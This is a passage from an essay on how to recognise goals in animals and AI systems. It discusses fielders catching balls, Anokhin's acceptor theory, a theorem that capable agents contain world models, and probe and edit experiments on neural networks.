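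This is good evidence that fielders do not rely on the optical rule alone. It is less clear that they have a mental model of gravity. The landing places were only three metres from the participants, who never learned whether they had reached the right spot. Aguado and López-Moliner themselves lean towards the view that the visual system exploits gravity as a regularity of the environment without representing it.

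Even if a fielder follows the optical rule, it describes only how to run to a ball, so something else must determine whether the fielder runs at all. A spectator standing beside the fielder receives almost the same light and does not run. If the umpire stops play while the ball is in the air, the fielder may stop too, although the light has not changed. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that the rule also does not explain how fielders judge whether they can catch a ball.

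So the ecological case succeeds against one part of Anokhin's theory. A fielder could act for the sake of a catch without an advance pattern of how the ball will look and feel in the glove. But something in the fielder must still select catching over watching and set the required change in h to "steady". This is much less than an acceptor, but it is still a required value that depends on what the fielder is trying to achieve.

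### Outcomes that nobody is aiming at

Robots can produce an orderly result without any required value for it. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, describe small robots with one rule, to turn away from any obstacle they detected. The experimenters switched off the front sensor, so a robot that met a block head-on pushed it along until it detected another obstacle at its side and turned. Together, several robots gathered scattered blocks into heaps.

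Wilson and Golonka use the robots to show how much a simple body in the right surroundings can do without representing the outcome. But they also conclude that the robots were not trying to tidy up, which helps those who argue that a goal must be represented. If the blocks were too wide to fit between the side sensors, the robots would avoid them, no heaps would form, and the robots would not adjust. The robots are therefore not evidence that a system can have a goal without representing it. The fielder is the better example for the ecological case, because the fielder does compensate when the wind moves the ball.

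Rajcic and Søgaard cite a finding that lies between the two. Researchers recording from mice found brain cells that track how far the animal has progressed through a task, whatever the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. But if the same cell responds halfway to the water and halfway to the door, something else in the mouse has to distinguish the two journeys.

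### Must a capable system contain a model of its world?

Many artificial agents learn a policy by trial and error, with no component that predicts what will happen. *Visual anticipation of the future path* calls control model-free when a controller responds directly to available information, and predictive when the organism also represents how its environment changes. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for model-free control on the grounds that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember or predict.

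Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot hold for an agent that is good at enough different things. They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
2. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and always has at least two actions.
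3. The agent receives a goal as an input. The goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this square at some point", or a choice between such sequences.
4. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ an estimate calculated only from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1,

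|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The mouse on the icy floor goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75. If it is at least 90 per cent as successful as the best possible mouse and can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.20. With 101 subgoals the limit is 0.06, and with 1,001 it is 0.02. Even if the mouse is only half as successful as the best, the estimate is within 0.09 with 101 subgoals.

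The method is to offer the agent two goals it cannot achieve together and see which it pursues. In a simplified version, the mouse must step right 100 times and declare beforehand whether it will slip at most k times or more than k. A competent mouse would switch its answer when k is near 25, which would reveal that it slips about a quarter of the time. The proof needs only n simple either-or goals of this kind.

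Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption, but the method's average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and narrows the set of goals the proof requires.

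The theorem applies to systems with wide abilities, such as an assistant that can carry out long and unfamiliar instructions. It does not refute the ecological account of catching, because a fielder's rule serves one kind of task. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no model. Even a good agent may have no information about rare events, since the bound permits a large relative error when P is small.

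The result also concerns what an observer can recover from the policy, however the policy is implemented. An enormous table of moves that met the four assumptions would contain a model in this sense, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved that the agent uses the model to plan.

### A map is not a destination

A model of the environment does not determine what the agent wants. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it can have the same knowledge of the ice. In the theorem, the goal is an input from outside, and the model has to work for every goal the agent might receive. The model corresponds to Bernstein's probable future, and someone adds the required future to it.

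In Richens and colleagues' account, planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method works out the model from a policy and a goal. Because their method needs the goal as an input, researchers who have only the policy cannot use the theorem to discover a hidden goal. If they assume the wrong goal, they may recover the wrong model.

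The theorem does help indirectly in applying the Russian criteria. An agent that is good at many long tasks must have learned enough to predict the results of its actions, and an acceptor needs such predictions. The substitution and editing tests are still needed to determine whether the agent singles out one predicted result as the standard for judging what happens.

### Information that a network never uses

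A probe may find the target's position in a network that does not use it, and the maze experiment with GPT-OSS-20B did not rule this out. Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, raises the same problem in neuroscience. The brain has so many connections that almost any signal will correlate with a task under some conditions. He would accept that a signal is part of a model only if changing it impaired behaviour in the specific way the model predicts, and he thinks experiments on brains have rarely shown this.

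Trained networks are easier to work with, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them. The Sokoban edits, which sent the network down a longer route, come close to Mangalam's standard. A probe result without such an experiment should count as a suggestion of where to investigate.

Richens and colleagues warn that these edits can involve a circular argument. Researchers who assume that a network will respond sensibly to a changed model have already assumed that it contains a model. This is a real risk if they keep trying probes until an edit works and then report only that one. The risk is much smaller if they predict the new behaviour beforehand and report the failures, since an edit may not change the network's behaviour at all.

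Rajcic and Søgaard use their own experiment to argue against looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from the connection strengths which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements can perform the same task. This finding is a good reason not to expect one "goal detector" to work on every network, but it has little bearing on a probe fitted to a single network's activations. The networks were also only sorting points into two classes, which does not involve bringing about a result.

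### Is "comparator" just another word for intention?

Mangalam also objects that internal models explain nothing. To use a prediction, a nervous system has to compare it with sensory input, work out the discrepancy and decide how to respond. He argues that each step needs an inner interpreter of the signals, which would need its own inner interpreter, and so on. The usual reply is that the steps happen automatically. Mangalam answers that this only hides the interpreter at a lower level.

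The usual reply is right about the comparison itself. A metal strip closes a switch at 20 degrees without anyone reading the temperature, and the subtraction in Bernstein's ring is just as mechanical. The regress would begin only if comparing two signals took as much intelligence as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and subtraction takes almost none.

The objection is stronger against the parts of Anokhin's theory that have no such mechanism. He equated the appearance of the acceptor with that of an intention. If someone explains a dog's surprise by saying that the meat failed to match the dog's acceptor, and the only evidence for the acceptor is the surprise, the explanation is circular. The objection is stronger still against the decision stage, because its name describes what has to happen and the theory does not explain how.

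Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination, disrupts movement, and many researchers take this as evidence that the cerebellum predicts the results of commands. Mangalam points out that damage to a structure that only kept movements in time would produce similar symptoms. To do more than rename what it explains, a theory has to predict something that its rivals do not. The acceptor theory predicts that editing the expected object will change which object ends the search, while a theory based only on timing does not.

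He also asks what makes a pattern of activity mean anything. In the maze, a working answer is that the pattern stands for a coin because coin marks on the map produce it and because it makes the network accept coins and reject keys. This is enough to predict what the network will do, though a philosopher may want more from a theory of meaning.

### Choosing an approach

A company that buys access to a language model usually cannot inspect its activations, so it must rely on behavioural tests. These are best for establishing how reliably a system brings about a stated outcome and whether it adapts when the usual means stop working. The tester needs a list of candidate outcomes, environments that can be altered, and a separate estimate of the system's ability, because a failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. On the ecological view, the tester can also use them to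 recognise a goal in a system that steers by a rule like the fielder's, without representing the goal.

The intentional stance is the quickest of the three approaches for predicting an unfamiliar system. The evidence that it applies is a record of predictions made in advance, including some in new situations, that are more accurate than those of a simple mechanical rule. Without that comparison, the stance is too easy to apply. Richens and colleagues note that one could assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that chooses at random.

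The advance-model approach is the most demanding, but it is the best at distinguishing systems before their behaviour diverges. It requires access to the activations, a prediction of what each edit to them should do, and a devaluation test to show that the expected result is also a goal. A negative result is weak evidence, because a system might steer by a quantity that nobody thought to look for.
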